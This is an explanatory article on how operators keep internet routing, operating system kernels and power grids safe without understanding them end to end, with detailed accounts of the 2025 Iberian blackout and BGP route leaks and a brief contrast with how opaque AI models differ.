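# How operators keep critical systems safe without understanding them end to end

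## Systems that no one fully understands

Thousands of people in separate organisations built critical systems such as internet routing, large operating systems and power grids over decades, mostly by adding to what was already there. Each is a grown system, meaning that it has no complete design or model to consult. An engineer at an internet provider knows that provider's network and something about neighbouring networks. A Linux developer may know one family of graphics chips in depth and very little about the rest of the system. Yet these systems work nearly all the time, and their operators repair many faults before the public notices them.

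Operators manage this with practices that do not require full understanding: spare capacity, automatic defences, checks where one organisation's network or code meets another's, gradual release of changes, monitoring, incident reviews and recovery rehearsals. These practices have a long record, including some very large failures. Developers of AI models have reason to study that record because they also run systems they cannot fully explain, though the cause is different.

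### Internet routing

The internet is made up of autonomous systems (ASes), networks that each have one operator and exchange routes with other networks. Internet providers, universities and cloud companies all run them. *A Day in the Life of BGP* (Huston, 2025) counted 83,739 ASes on 8 May 2025. Of these, 72,181 were at the edge of the internet and announced only their own addresses, while the other 11,558 also carried routes for other networks.

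A prefix identifies a block of internet addresses by the leading digits they all share. In IPv4, the older of the two address formats in use, an address has 32 binary digits, so a prefix that fixes the first 24 leaves 8 free and covers 2^8 = 256 addresses. *BGP in 2025* (Huston, 2026) reports that the global routing table held about 1,050,000 IPv4 prefixes in January 2026.

Networks use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP), first specified in 1989, to announce which prefixes they can reach. The network that holds a prefix announces it to its neighbours, and each neighbour compares the announcement with the routes it already has. If the new route is better, the neighbour stores it, adds its own AS number to the list of networks the route has passed through, and announces the result to its own neighbours. This list, the AS path, prevents loops because a network rejects any route whose path already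 contains its own number. Other things being equal, networks also prefer the route with the shorter path. When a route disappears, a network uses the next best one it has stored. If it has none, it announces to its neighbours that it can no longer reach the prefix. When two announced prefixes overlap, traffic follows the smaller, more specific one.

Commercial agreements often affect how networks route traffic. A customer network pays a provider to connect it to the rest of the internet, while peers exchange traffic for their own customers, usually without payment. Most operators therefore announce their customers' routes to everyone, since customers pay for the traffic, but announce routes learned from a peer or a provider only to their customers. Route leaks usually happen when a network breaks this rule. It then carries traffic between two other networks without being paid, and may not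 have the capacity for it. The contracts behind the rule are mostly private, so outsiders have to infer them from the routes they can see.

The routes a network operator can see depend on where the network is. Huston compared the IPv4 tables of 1,026 routers that feed two public archives and found that the totals differed by around 50,000 routes. There is "no single authoritative view" of the routing table, so a network at the edge of Australia and one in the middle of Europe can have different tables that each accurately show what that network can reach.

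The table also changes constantly. On 8 May 2025, a day Huston chose because nothing notable happened, one ordinary router received 992,869 updates. Adding the new prefixes and removing the old ones should have taken about 5,000. Many of the rest came from a small number of networks shifting their traffic between paths, and these updates barely changed the router's own forwarding decisions.

### Operating systems

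The kernel is the core of an operating system. It divides memory and processor time among programs, and it controls disks, screens and network hardware through code called drivers. When an ordinary program crashes, the rest of the system normally keeps running. But the kernel has unrestricted access to the machine, so a fault there can stop the whole computer.

Linux is the kernel in Android phones and in most servers. Slashdot's *AI Makes Linux 7.4 Merge Window the Largest in Kernel History* (2026) quotes a count by the news site Phoronix, which found 41.6 million lines in the Linux source at the start of November 2026. Of these, 31.4 million were code and the rest were comments and blank lines. Any one computer runs only part of this code. Leemhuis's *Linux breaks through the 40 million line mark* notes that more than half of the code consists of drivers. A given machine needs only a few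 of them, so different machines run different selections of the code, and nobody can test every selection.

Linus Torvalds, who started the Linux kernel project, is the only person who can merge changes into the main version, but he does not read them all. The kernel documentation's *How the development process works* explains that the kernel is divided into subsystems, such as networking and memory management, and that most have a maintainer who decides which changes to accept. Maintainers collect changes from developers and from other maintainers below them, then ask Torvalds to merge the whole batch. He looks closely at some changes and takes most on trust. In an older release, 2.6.38, he personally selected 112 of more than 9,500 changes.

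The load on this chain of trust has grown quickly. Version 6.19, released in February 2026, had a record 2,141 contributing developers (Corbet, 2026, *Development statistics for 6.19*). Version 7.3, released that October, had 3,021, including 807 first-time contributors (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026, *Linux 7.3 is the biggest kernel ever and delivers faster storage*). AI tools account for part of the increase. Jakub Kicinski, who maintains the networking code, estimated that between a third and a half of the networking changes queued for the next release looked like low-priority fixes and tidying done with AI. Kicinski described the maintainers as "completely overwhelmed", although they were using several AI models to help with review.

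Microsoft alone owns Windows, but it has long let other companies' code run inside the Windows kernel, which the journalist Geller describes as the operating system's "most powerful environment". Hardware makers put drivers there, and antivirus companies put parts of their products there to watch everything else. Microsoft did not write this code and does not control what the other companies' customers have come to depend on. In April 2026, for example, a Windows update began blocking a third-party driver with a known security hole. Microsoft's *April 2026 Windows security updates introduce protections to known vulnerable kernel drivers* (2026) warned that backup programs relying on the driver might no longer be able to open their own disk images.

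Microsoft is trying to move some of this code out of the kernel. In June 2025, Microsoft's *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* announced a preview of Windows features that let antivirus products run like ordinary programs. According to Windows Report's *Microsoft Overhauls Windows Driver Building and Signing Process*, Windows will continue to support outside drivers in the kernel, but Microsoft expects much less of such code in the coming years.

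### Power grids

A power grid has to match supply to demand at every moment, because the wires store almost no energy. Large grids carry alternating current, which reverses direction and back again 50 times a second (50 hertz) in Europe and 60 times in North America. The conventional generators on a connected grid all turn in step, so the whole grid shares one frequency. The grid of continental Europe stretches from Portugal to Turkey, and a power station failure in Spain shows up within seconds on a frequency meter in Poland.

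The frequency moves because the spinning generators make up any shortfall out of their own motion. If a large power station suddenly disconnects, the remaining machines give up some of their rotational energy to cover the gap, and so they slow down. The initial rate of fall is

f × ΔP / (2H)

where f is the normal frequency, ΔP is the missing power as a share of the generators' total rated capacity, and H is the stored rotational energy, expressed as the number of seconds for which it could supply that full capacity. With f at 50 hertz, a loss of 2% and H at 5 seconds, the frequency starts to fall at 0.1 hertz per second. Left alone, it would drop a full hertz in about ten seconds. No control room can telephone round the power stations in that time, so the first response has to be automatic.

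Voltage, the electrical pressure that drives current through the wires, can be too high in one region and too low in another while the frequency is normal in both. To keep it within limits, operators balance reactive power, which is energy that moves back and forth without doing any work. The coils in motors and transformers take in this energy to build up a magnetic field and give it back twice in every cycle. The current that carries it still uses capacity on the lines. Too little reactive power in an area lowers the voltage, and too much raises it. Long lines absorb a lot of it when they are heavily loaded and produce it when they are lightly loaded. A surplus several hundred kilometres away is therefore of little use, and each area needs its own equipment to supply or absorb reactive power.

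Many companies share responsibility for the electricity grid. Separate operators run the high-voltage networks of different countries or regions, other companies run the local wires, and still others own the power stations. Households own a growing number of solar panels. Electricity flows across these boundaries over every available path, according to the physical properties of the lines, so power that one country sells to another may flow partly through a third.

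### Size, ownership and change

Three separate things prevent anyone from knowing such a system whole, and each calls for a different remedy.

Size is the obvious reason that no one fully understands some systems. Reading the Linux kernel's code at one line a second, eight hours a day, would take about 1,090 working days, or more than four years. But size is probably the easiest of the three reasons to deal with, because people can divide a large system among themselves, as the kernel's maintainers do. This works reasonably well as long as the boundaries between the parts are clear.

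Divided ownership is a harder problem, because operators cannot read information that somebody else holds. BGP is simple enough for Huston to summarise in two paragraphs, but the path traffic takes depends on contracts and settings inside other companies. Similarly, grid engineers have known the equations of alternating current for more than a century, but they may not know how thousands of solar installations they do not own will react to a sudden jump in voltage. The remedies are agreements to share data, or rules that limit what one party can do to another.

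Even if one owner had written an accurate description of the whole system, it would start to go out of date as soon as it was finished, because these systems change constantly. Linux 7.3 took in 18,765 changes over roughly nine weeks, or about 300 a day. On a grid, the set of running power stations differs between morning and evening, so the effects of the next failure change too. The only remedy is to keep checking the description against the system.

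### The STELLA report and Woods' theorem

Engineers and researchers who study large websites have a rule called Woods' theorem, after David Woods of Ohio State University. It holds that as a system becomes more complex, "the accuracy of any single agent's own model of that system decreases rapidly". An agent can be a person or a program. The rule appears at the start of *STELLA*, SNAFUcatchers' report on a workshop that about 20 people attended in New York in March 2017, during a winter storm of the same name. SNAFUcatchers was a consortium of the online marketplace Etsy, IBM, the stock exchange IEX and Ohio State. At the workshop, each team of practitioners presented an incident from its own company and answered the others' questions about it.

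In one case, engineers were trying to set up a single test server, but the installation failed because the stored version of Apache, the program that delivers web pages, did not suit a new application. They changed the installation recipe to fetch the newest version and did not expect this to affect any other machine. But an automatic process that checked for new recipes every ten minutes began to apply this one to several hundred servers, where the new Apache failed to start. The site kept running on a handful of servers whose updating process happened to be broken. Some of the monitoring tools also depended on Apache, so the engineers could not see parts of the problem while they worked on it.

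In another case, even the simplest commands on a main server took minutes to finish, though nothing on the server seemed to be wrong. The cause was a separate downstream program that processed log messages and had nearly stopped accepting them. An audit tool recorded every command that staff typed, and each command had to wait while the tool tried to write to the blocked log. In the remaining case, a system for building and testing software stalled. An outside supplier ran its message queue and assured the team that the queue was healthy. The system recovered after the team moved to a new queue.

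The weaknesses behind these incidents had been present for weeks or months before a minor event triggered each incident. The experts were surprised every time. SNAFUcatchers trace this to the fact that nobody sees a running program directly. Engineers have to infer what it is doing from what their screens show, and their mental models are incomplete and go stale. The engineers were good at starting from a partial model and correcting it quickly as evidence came in.

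Despite its name, the theorem has no proof, and three incidents are weak evidence for a general law. The companies chose the cases themselves, and in each one the staff contained the problem before it became a full outage. The cases show that skilled people held wrong models of systems they worked on every day, but not how fast the accuracy of such models falls as systems become more complex.

The claim is plausible because the number of possible interactions grows faster than the number of components, as Adrian Colyer points out in a summary of *STELLA*. Ten components form 45 pairs, and a hundred form 4,950. If each of the hundred can be either working or failed, there are 2^100 possible states, roughly a 1 followed by 30 zeros. Two components designed never to communicate can still affect each other if they share a disk or a network link. Most of these combinations will never matter, but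 nobody can tell in advance which ones will.

### Complex interactions and tight coupling

An incomplete model does more harm in some systems than in others. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow, who had studied the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, attributed the difference to two properties of the system.

The first property is complex interactions, which are sequences of events that are unfamiliar, or unplanned and unexpected, and that operators either cannot see or cannot immediately understand. Perrow contrasted them with linear interactions, which follow the normal order of work. When a machine on an assembly line stops, parts pile up behind it, the next station runs out, and everyone can see why. The blocked log in the workshop case was a complex interaction because nothing about the slow command suggested that a program on the far side of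 the network was involved.

The second is tight coupling, in which one failure spreads to other parts faster than people can step in. Tightly coupled processes cannot wait, their steps have to happen in a fixed order, and they have little slack. A system can have either property without the other. A university has many unexpected interactions, but people usually have time to deal with them. Perrow classed power grids, like dams, as tightly coupled systems whose interactions were mostly linear. He also argued that systems with both properties will eventually have serious accidents whatever their operators do, but other researchers dispute this.

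How tightly a system is coupled depends partly on its design. A BGP announcement, correct or not, can spread worldwide within minutes. A change to the Linux kernel normally spends weeks in testing before a release, though a fault in it can then stop a machine immediately. In the Apache case, the servers updated at staggered intervals, so the site slowed down gradually and the engineers had time to work out what was happening.

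### How AI models differ

An AI model is hard to understand mainly because its parts do not explain its behaviour, rather than because its ownership is divided or it constantly changes. One organisation usually holds the program, the training data and the weights, which are the learned numbers, often many billions of them, that determine the model's output. The weights normally stay fixed between updates, and the developer can copy the model, run it again on the same input and read any number inside it at any step. But nobody wrote the individual weights. An automatic procedure adjusted them in small steps until the model did better on its training tasks, without recording what any of them is for. A line of kernel code, by contrast, has an author and a purpose, and often a maintainer who knows what would break without it. Researchers have linked some patterns inside models to recognisable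 concepts, but developers cannot yet work out from the weights how a model will respond to a situation that nobody has tried. An opaque model is one whose behaviour comes from learned weights in this way, and whose developers cannot fully explain that behaviour or predict it from the weights.

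## Safety margins and automatic defences in power grids

Grid operators cannot predict which line or power station will fail next, or why. Lightning, a broken wire, a faulty switch or a wrong setting can each take a line out of service within a fraction of a second. Operators therefore prepare for the loss of a line or station, whatever the cause. They keep enough spare capacity to survive it. If that margin is not enough, automatic defences respond to simple measurements such as frequency, so nobody has to work out what went wrong before they act. This approach usually works, but it failed in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025, even though the automatic disconnection of customers, a last resort, operated as designed.

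### The N-1 criterion

The N-1 criterion requires a grid to stay within its limits after suddenly losing any single major component, such as a line, transformer or generator. N is the number of components in service, so N-1 means all but one.

Suppose three identical lines, each able to carry 500 MW, supply a city that uses 900 MW. Each line carries 300 MW. If one fails, its share moves at once to the other two, which then carry 450 MW each, and operators don't need to act. Now suppose demand grows to 1,100 MW. Each line carries about 367 MW, well below its limit, but if one fails, the other two have to carry 550 MW each. An overloaded line heats up and sags, so protection equipment disconnects it to prevent damage. The last line then has to carry all 1,100 MW, so it disconnects too, and the city loses its supply even though two of its three lines are undamaged.

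The city can therefore safely draw at most 1,000 MW, even though the lines could carry 1,500 MW between them. A third of the capacity has to go unused on an ordinary day. This share is smaller on a larger network. With ten such lines, the limit would be 4,500 MW out of 5,000 MW, so only a tenth would go unused.

Real lines do not share power equally, and the effect of losing one depends on which power stations are running, so operators use software to simulate possible losses on a model of the current grid. These tools typically run every 5 or 10 minutes, according to *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026), a technical note from EPRI, an American electricity research institute. Operators can therefore apply the N-1 criterion without knowing why a component might fail, but they still need a fairly accurate model of how the rest of the grid would respond.

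The criterion also does not cover another failure before operators have restored the margin. With two lines left and 900 MW of demand, losing one more would put 900 MW on a line built for 500 MW. To restore the margin, operators have to start generators nearer the city, redirect power or reduce demand, all of which take time.

On 4 July 2025, a broken wire disconnected a 400-kilovolt (kV) line in the Czech Republic. The grid at first survived, as operating rules require after the loss of any single line. Generation in one part of the system then fell unexpectedly, and within a couple of minutes other lines were becoming overloaded. A 220 kV line disconnected, and then so did the area's two remaining connections to the rest of the grid. This account comes from ENTSO-E's *4 July 2025 grid incident in the Czech Republic* (2026), which summarises an expert inquiry for the association of Europe's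 high-voltage grid operators.

### Inertia, reserves and load shedding

When a grid suddenly loses generation, the inertia of the remaining generators, meaning their resistance to slowing down, limits how fast the frequency falls. The formula in the previous section expressed the missing power as a share of capacity. With both quantities in units of power, the initial rate of fall is

f0 × ΔP / (2 × H × S)

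where ΔP is now the generation lost and S is the total rated capacity of the generators still running. As before, f0 is the normal frequency and H is the generators' stored energy, in seconds of full output. Engineers rate generators in gigavolt-amperes (GVA), and 1 GVA of capacity can deliver at most 1 GW of useful power. The 2 is there because rotational energy depends on the square of speed, so a machine that slows by 1% gives up about 2% of its energy.

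If a 50 hertz grid with S at 30 GVA and H at 3 seconds loses 1.5 GW, its frequency starts to fall at 50 × 1.5 / (2 × 3 × 30), or about 0.42 hertz per second. Without any other response, it would reach 49 hertz in 2.4 seconds, or in 1.2 seconds with half the stored energy. Solar panels and batteries have no heavy rotating parts, so a grid that relies on them has less inertia unless their owners install controls that imitate inertia or the operator adds rotating machines.

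Inertia slows the fall in frequency, but it cannot replace the missing power for long, so operators pay some power stations and batteries to hold back part of their output. Automatic controllers release this reserve within seconds as the frequency falls. Slower reserves then bring the frequency back to normal, which frees the fast ones for the next loss. A reserve is useful only if the equipment works when it is needed. In North America, unplanned outages took 9.2% of conventional generation out of service in 2025, while in earlier years the figure rarely exceeded 8%. Utility Dive reports these figures from the annual review by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the continent's grids.

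If the reserves are not enough, the next defence is load shedding, which means deliberately disconnecting some customers to save the rest of the grid. Automatic switches called relays measure the frequency and disconnect blocks of demand as the frequency falls past set thresholds. In Spain, they first disconnect pumps that hydroelectric plants use to store energy by moving water uphill, some at 49.5 hertz and more at 49.3. At 49 hertz they start to disconnect industrial customers and parts of the local networks, according to *Blackout in the Spanish Peninsular Electrical System the 28th of April 2025* (2025) by Red Eléctrica (REE), which operates Spain's high-voltage grid.

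A load-shedding relay disconnects customers when the grid's frequency falls too low, without instructions from a control room. It does this whether the grid lost a nuclear plant to a mechanical fault or a dozen wind farms to a storm. When the frequency of Britain's grid fell suddenly in August 2019, more than a million customers lost power for nearly an hour, according to the UK Energy Research Centre's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026), but most of the country kept its supply.

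EPRI found that over the past five years, load shedding has often delivered less relief than operators expected in major events. Solar panels on local networks are one likely reason. If a district uses 30 MW and its own panels produce 20 MW, it draws only 10 MW from the wider grid, so disconnecting it saves only 10 MW. If its panels produce more than it uses, disconnecting it makes the shortage worse. Many operators used to check the amount of demand available for shedding only once a year or less, and mainly for times of peak demand. Some now display it continuously in their control rooms.

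A grid can also split into islands. When the generators in one region fall out of step with the rest, power surges back and forth over the lines between them. Protection equipment opens those lines, which keeps the disturbance out of the healthy region. The disturbed region then has to balance supply and demand alone. In the Czech incident, the isolated area had so little generation that load shedding could not stop the fall in frequency, and the island collapsed immediately.

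### Oscillations and rising voltage in Spain

The blackout of 28 April 2025 cut off power to more than 50 million people in Spain and Portugal. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), a briefing on the expert panel's final report, describes it as the worst on the European grid in over 20 years and the first there to result from overvoltage. The operators' calculations had shown that the grid met the N-1 criterion that morning, according to Digital Substation's summary of the report.

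The day began normally. Spain was exporting about 5 GW, with a lot of solar power coming from the south-west. Voltages began to vary more at about 9:00, and shortly after 10:30 part of the 400 kV network came close to 435 kV, Spain's upper limit. Soon after 11:00, voltages at some substations rose by about 30 kV in five minutes, and transformers supplying the railways disconnected. REE later described this as a possible prelude to what happened at noon.

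At 12:03, power flows and voltages in Spain and Portugal began to swing about 0.6 times a second, and did so for nearly five minutes. The panel traced this oscillation to the power electronics that connect generators to the grid in part of southern Spain, and REE suspects one large solar plant. A slower oscillation, with one swing every five seconds, followed at 12:19. It had a familiar pattern, in which distant ends of the European grid move against each other.

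Operators have to stop such oscillations before they grow large enough to split a grid. The Spanish and French operators followed an agreed procedure. They brought more lines into service, reduced Spain's exports and switched a direct-current link with France to a constant flow of 1,000 MW. These measures damped the oscillations but also raised the voltage, because lightly loaded lines produce reactive power.

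The oscillations had also lowered the voltage, so operators had disconnected some shunt reactors, large coils that lower the voltage by absorbing reactive power. When the oscillations stopped, the voltage began to rise while fewer reactors were in service. REE's staff started to reconnect them and asked for a gas-fired power station in the south to start up and help control the voltage, but it could not be ready until 14:00.

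### Why nothing held the voltage down

At 12:32 the voltage on the 400 kV network was below 420 kV and there were no notable oscillations. Several kinds of equipment could in principle have kept the voltage below 420 kV.

Wind and solar plants in Spain mostly ran at a fixed power factor, so they absorbed reactive power in proportion to their output, regardless of the voltage. One group of plants near Granada was producing 355 MW and absorbing 165 Mvar (megavolt-amperes reactive) of reactive power. During the minute after 12:32:00, large renewable plants reduced their output by about 500 MW, and the voltage rose as their absorption fell. Plants that adjusted to the voltage would have absorbed more instead. UKERC points out that the equipment could have done this. Spanish rules did not require it, however, and REE was still waiting for regulators to approve a change.

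Conventional power stations had to adjust their reactive power, but several large ones reached the required value less than 75% of the time, according to the panel's findings reported in Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*. The rules did not specify how quickly stations should respond and set no financial penalty for falling short.

At 12:32, about 58% of Spain's shunt reactor capacity was in service. The rest could have helped too, but staff had to connect it by hand and did not have time.

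The grid also had little room between the highest permitted voltage and the voltage at which power stations would disconnect. Most of Europe keeps its 400 kV networks between 380 and 420 kV, but Spain allowed up to 435 kV. Spanish generators only had to stay connected up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on their age. Some owners had also set their protection equipment to disconnect at lower voltages than the rules allowed, or without the delay that would have let a brief spike pass.

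### The collapse

The table combines times and figures from the ENTSO-E briefing with more detailed ones from Power Magazine and Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout*, which covers the panel's earlier factual report.

| Time on 28 April 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:00 to 12:32:57 | Large renewable plants reduce output by about 500 MW. Smaller wind and solar plants lose another 208 MW, and the demand that local networks place on the main grid rises by about 317 MW. |
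| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, removing 355 MW of generation. |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants near Badajoz disconnect, removing 727 MW. |
| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants in five provinces disconnect, removing 928 MW. |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe. Load shedding starts. |
| 12:33:20 to 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to Morocco and then France disconnect. |
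| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France disconnects, and the Iberian grid collapses. |

The Granada transformer disconnected while the voltage on its 400 kV side was 417.9 kV, within even the stricter European limit. Its protection equipment had detected an overvoltage on the 220 kV side. A transformer's taps are adjustable settings that determine the ratio between its two voltages. REE infers that the taps were still set for the low voltages of a few minutes earlier. When the transformer disconnected, the grid lost the 165 Mvar of reactive power absorption connected through it, and the local voltage rose to 424 kV.

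Each later disconnection also removed plants that had been absorbing reactive power and left some lines more lightly loaded, so the voltage rose further and more plants disconnected. Rooftop solar panels also switched themselves off, which the grid operators could not see. About three seconds after the first loss near Badajoz, Iberia lost synchronism with the rest of the continent. By then Spain, which had been exporting to France two minutes earlier, was importing 3,807 MW.

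The frequency fell because so much generation had been lost. INESC TEC, a Portuguese research institute, put the rate of fall in Portugal at more than 1.5 hertz per second, over three times the rate in the worked example. This triggered load shedding, which the panel confirmed performed as required. In Spain, the relays disconnected about 2,600 MW of pumps before disconnecting other customers.

But disconnecting customers also reduces the load on the lines, which raises the voltage. REE found that load shedding spread the overvoltage from the south of Spain into the north. More power stations disconnected, so the shortage that the relays were meant to correct kept growing. Meanwhile, the direct-current link continued to send 1,000 MW from the collapsing grid to France, because operators had fixed its flow half an hour earlier to damp the oscillations.

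Splitting the grid protected neighbouring grids. France lost about 7 MW of demand and one nuclear unit, and the rest of Europe had no significant disturbance. Restarting the Iberian grid took until the early hours of the next morning.

### The assumptions behind automatic defences

The panel's simulations showed that larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade. They also showed that Iberia would have fallen out of step even with much more inertia, although some commentators blamed a lack of it. More inertia would have slowed the fall in frequency, but the voltage would still have disconnected power stations.

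Load shedding is fast because it does not diagnose the individual failure, but it still depends on its designers' assumption about the type of failure. They assumed that a falling frequency means demand exceeds the available generation, and that removing demand will therefore help. That is correct for almost any shortage, whatever caused it. In Spain the shortage was real, but overvoltage had caused it, and shedding load made the overvoltage worse.

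The N-1 criterion has a similar weakness, because it treats the loss of each component as a separate event. Many of the day's problems, which REE's report counts up to "N-12", had a shared cause, so they were less of a coincidence than the count suggests. If five plants each have a one in a thousand chance of disconnecting in a given hour, and the failures are independent, the chance of losing all five in the same hour is one in a thousand million million. But if all five disconnect whenever the voltage passes a certain level, the chance of losing them all is the chance that the voltage passes that level.

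The panel called the blackout the first of its kind, but voltages in Spain had repeatedly exceeded their limits before, and generators and customers had often disconnected as a result, according to EPRI. UKERC judged that the conditions on the day "should not have been unexpected or unmanageable". EPRI, which worked for Iberdrola and Endesa, owners of many Spanish power stations, stresses weaknesses in the operator's control of voltage. REE, the operator, stresses the failures of power station owners. Both have an interest in the outcome, and the panel found fault with power stations, the manual operation of reactors and the rules. In April 2026 another ENTSO-E panel also attributed a blackout in North Macedonia to overvoltage, Balkan Green Energy News reported.

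Some grids have automatic defences against abnormal voltage. According to EPRI, France's grid operator uses local controllers to switch about half of its reactors and similar equipment. In Sweden in 2022, a transformer fault lasted seven seconds, a very long time for a grid. Controllers switched 35 such devices in quick succession, which helped prevent a collapse. The Iberian panel recommended automatic switching for Spain, along with the 420 kV limit, wind and solar plants that respond to voltage, and defence plans that can handle rapid changes in voltage as well as frequency, but these recommendations are voluntary.

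### Data centres that disconnect together

Grid operators in North America have found another kind of failure that their studies had missed. In February 2025, data centres in the east of the continent suddenly cut their demand by 1,800 MW after a fault on the transmission network, Utility Dive reports. There were two such drops of more than 1,000 MW during 2025, and many of more than 100 MW, according to the American Public Power Association.

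A fault on a line makes the voltage in the surrounding area dip until protection equipment disconnects the line, usually within a fraction of a second. Data centres' backup power supplies protect their computers from such dips and can move the whole load onto batteries or generators. EEPower's *NERC Warns AI Data Centers Threaten Grid Reliability* explains that cooling equipment and the centres' own protection settings can also cut demand. Every data centre in the area experiences the same dip, so many can disconnect from the grid at the same moment.

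A sudden loss of demand makes the grid's frequency and voltage rise, the opposite of what happens when a power station is lost. Load shedding does not help. If the data centres later reconnect together, the grid has to supply all that power again. According to NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026), these drops in demand happen within seconds and leave operators little or no room to respond. Planners had already studied the loss of a line, but NERC (2026) acknowledged that their studies had not predicted the loss of so much demand with it.

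NERC began work on the problem after an incident in July 2024, according to *NERC Large Load Actions* by its chief engineer, Lauby (2026). NERC formed a task force that October and issued a first alert in September 2025. Replies to that alert showed that grid companies generally had no adequate way to manage the risk. On 4 May 2026 NERC issued a more urgent alert, *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026), which lists seven "essential actions".

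Most of these actions aim to give grid companies information that data centre owners hold. Planners should collect the settings of backup power supplies, including the voltage at which a data centre will reconnect and how long it will wait. They should then add the simultaneous loss of several data centres to the failures they simulate. Before a new centre starts up, engineers should where possible test it with its computers running and the voltage 10% above and below normal. Fault recorders should capture how it behaves in real disturbances, so that engineers can compare this with the model. The alert also calls for a new review when an owner changes a site's use, such as from cryptocurrency mining to AI training, since the same building may then load the grid differently.

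Grid companies had to report their progress by 3 August 2026, but they do not have to carry out the actions, and NERC cannot penalise them for declining. NERC is working on compulsory standards for the data centres themselves, which would apply from 20 MW of demand under a draft definition.

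## Filters and route checks between internet networks

An internet provider can only check each route announcement at its own border and decide whether to use it. Its routers compare a few facts in the announcement, such as the prefix and the AS path, with information prepared in advance. The route may have passed through several networks with which the provider has no contract, so the provider often cannot ask them how their equipment will behave, as a grid company can ask the owner of a data centre. It also cannot inspect their routers or find out why they announced the route.

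Operators have known for decades that, without such checks, one network can disrupt traffic far beyond its own. In April 1997, an American provider announced much of the internet's address space as its own and disrupted traffic worldwide. In February 2008, Pakistan Telecom tried to block YouTube inside Pakistan and accidentally made it unreachable for much of the world.

Both announcements gave the wrong origin, which is the network that first announces a prefix. *A Brief History of the Internet's Biggest BGP Incidents*, from LACNIC, the address registry for Latin America and the Caribbean, calls this mis-origination. In an AS path error, the origin is correct but a network wrongly becomes a step on the route to someone else's addresses. A check that catches wrong origins can miss path errors.

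### Prefix filters and route limits

Suppose network A buys its internet connection from provider B. Network C is also a customer of B, but it has another provider, D. B announces A's prefix to C, as a provider should, and C then announces it to D by mistake. D receives this AS path, with the origin last:

C B A

This is a route leak because C has passed one provider's route to another. If D uses the route, its traffic for A will flow through C.

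D can stop the leak with a prefix filter, which is a list of the prefixes that a particular neighbour may announce. Operators can build these lists from public registries where networks record their prefixes and customers. D's router rejects any prefix C announces that is not on C's list. A is not C's customer, so D rejects the leaked route.

But the filter does not check how a route reached C. If A used to be C's customer, A's prefix may still be on the list, and D would then accept the leak. In a reply to Snijders's *RPKI's 2025 Year in Review* (2026), an annual summary of signed routing records, one operator complained that networks have to register new customers but lose nothing by leaving old ones in place. Some of the resulting lists are too long for that operator's routers. Nick (2026), writing on a European operators' mailing list, added that there are no generic tools for this kind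 of filtering. Many organisations update their filters by hand or accept everything by default, "at least until the first major incident".

D can also limit the number of routes it accepts from C. If C normally announces 10 prefixes, D might set the limit at 50. If C then leaked the whole table of about a million routes, D's router would close the connection at the 51st, and D would also lose C's legitimate routes over that link. The limit would not stop the leak of A's single prefix, because it depends only on the number of routes.

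### Route origin validation

Route origin validation protects against routes that originate from the wrong AS. The holder of an address block signs a Route Origin Authorization (ROA), a record of the AS that may originate the block. A ROA can also include a maximum length, which lets the same AS announce smaller blocks within it. These records belong to the Resource Public Key Infrastructure (RPKI), in which regional registries certify who holds which addresses. Each network that uses the records runs a validator, a program that downloads them, checks their signatures and passes the results to the routers.

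*Beyond the Next Hop* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026) sets out the three possible results of checking a route against Route Origin Authorizations (ROAs). A ROA covers a route if the route's prefix is the same as the ROA's or lies inside it. The route is valid if at least one covering ROA matches its origin and length, invalid if ROAs cover it but none matches, and unknown if no ROA covers it.

Networks that enforce the check reject invalid routes but still accept unknown ones, because a registry could accidentally delete all its ROAs. Networks that accepted only valid routes would then lose contact with everyone who relied on those ROAs, as Job Snijders explained in a comment on *RPKI vs social engineering* (2026), published by APNIC, the Asia-Pacific address registry.

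In the example, the leaked path ends in A, the rightful origin, so the route is valid and D accepts it. D would reject the route if C had announced A's prefix as its own. A large leak in 2025 had the same form, spreading 31,258 routes for up to 20 minutes. Nearly all of them were existing routes with their correct origins, and the network monitoring company Kentik concluded that origin validation could not have limited the disruption.

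### BGP roles and signed lists of providers

*RFC 9234*, a newer standard from the IETF, the body that maintains the internet's protocols, addresses path errors by letting two networks state their relationship when their routers connect. If both routers declare themselves the provider, for example, the connection fails, so the operators discover the disagreement before it can cause a leak.

The standard also defines a mark called Only to Customer (OTC). A network attaches it, with its own AS number, when it announces a route to a customer or peer, and the route may then go only to customers. *BGP Role model* (Herdes, Xygkou and Zhang) describes a leak much like the one from C to D. B marks the route when it announces it to C. If C's router follows the standard, it will not announce the marked route to a provider. If C's router ignores the mark but passes it along, D rejects the route because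 it is marked and came from a customer. The leak gets through if neither B nor C supports the standard, because the route then has no mark. The mark is also unsigned, so a dishonest network can remove it.

Autonomous System Provider Authorization (ASPA) uses signed records in which each network lists its providers. The receiving network compares these lists with the AS path, the sequence of networks the route has passed through. A route that arrives from a customer should have passed from customer to provider at every step. Suppose a route starts at A and passes through B and C to D, which is C's provider. A's list includes B, but B's list does not include C, because C is B's customer, so D rejects the route. If B has not published a list, D cannot establish that the step from B to C was wrong and accepts the route.

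Routes from a provider can be more complicated, because they may climb from the origin, cross one link between peers and then descend through customers. The receiving network therefore checks such a path from both ends and rejects it if the climb and the descent do not meet. Zhang and Herdes, in *ASPA*, point out that a provider can still invent a peer link to another network and announce the false path to its own customers. The lists contain only providers, so the customers cannot use them to detect that the link does not exist.

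None of these signed records helps when a route disappears, because other networks have no way to validate a withdrawal. Facebook's own network withdrew routes during its 2021 outage, and the Iberian blackout removed about 5,500 routes from the global table for a day.

### Cox's extra routes in May 2025

Origin validation stopped much of an error by Cox Communications, a large American internet provider, from spreading. On 1 May 2025, Cox began to originate 4,651 extra routes, mostly in two bursts an hour apart, and withdrew them about five hours later. APNIC's *Analysis of a route leak* (2025) found that 4,644 of them were invalid. No ROA covered the other seven, so even networks that enforced the check would have accepted them.

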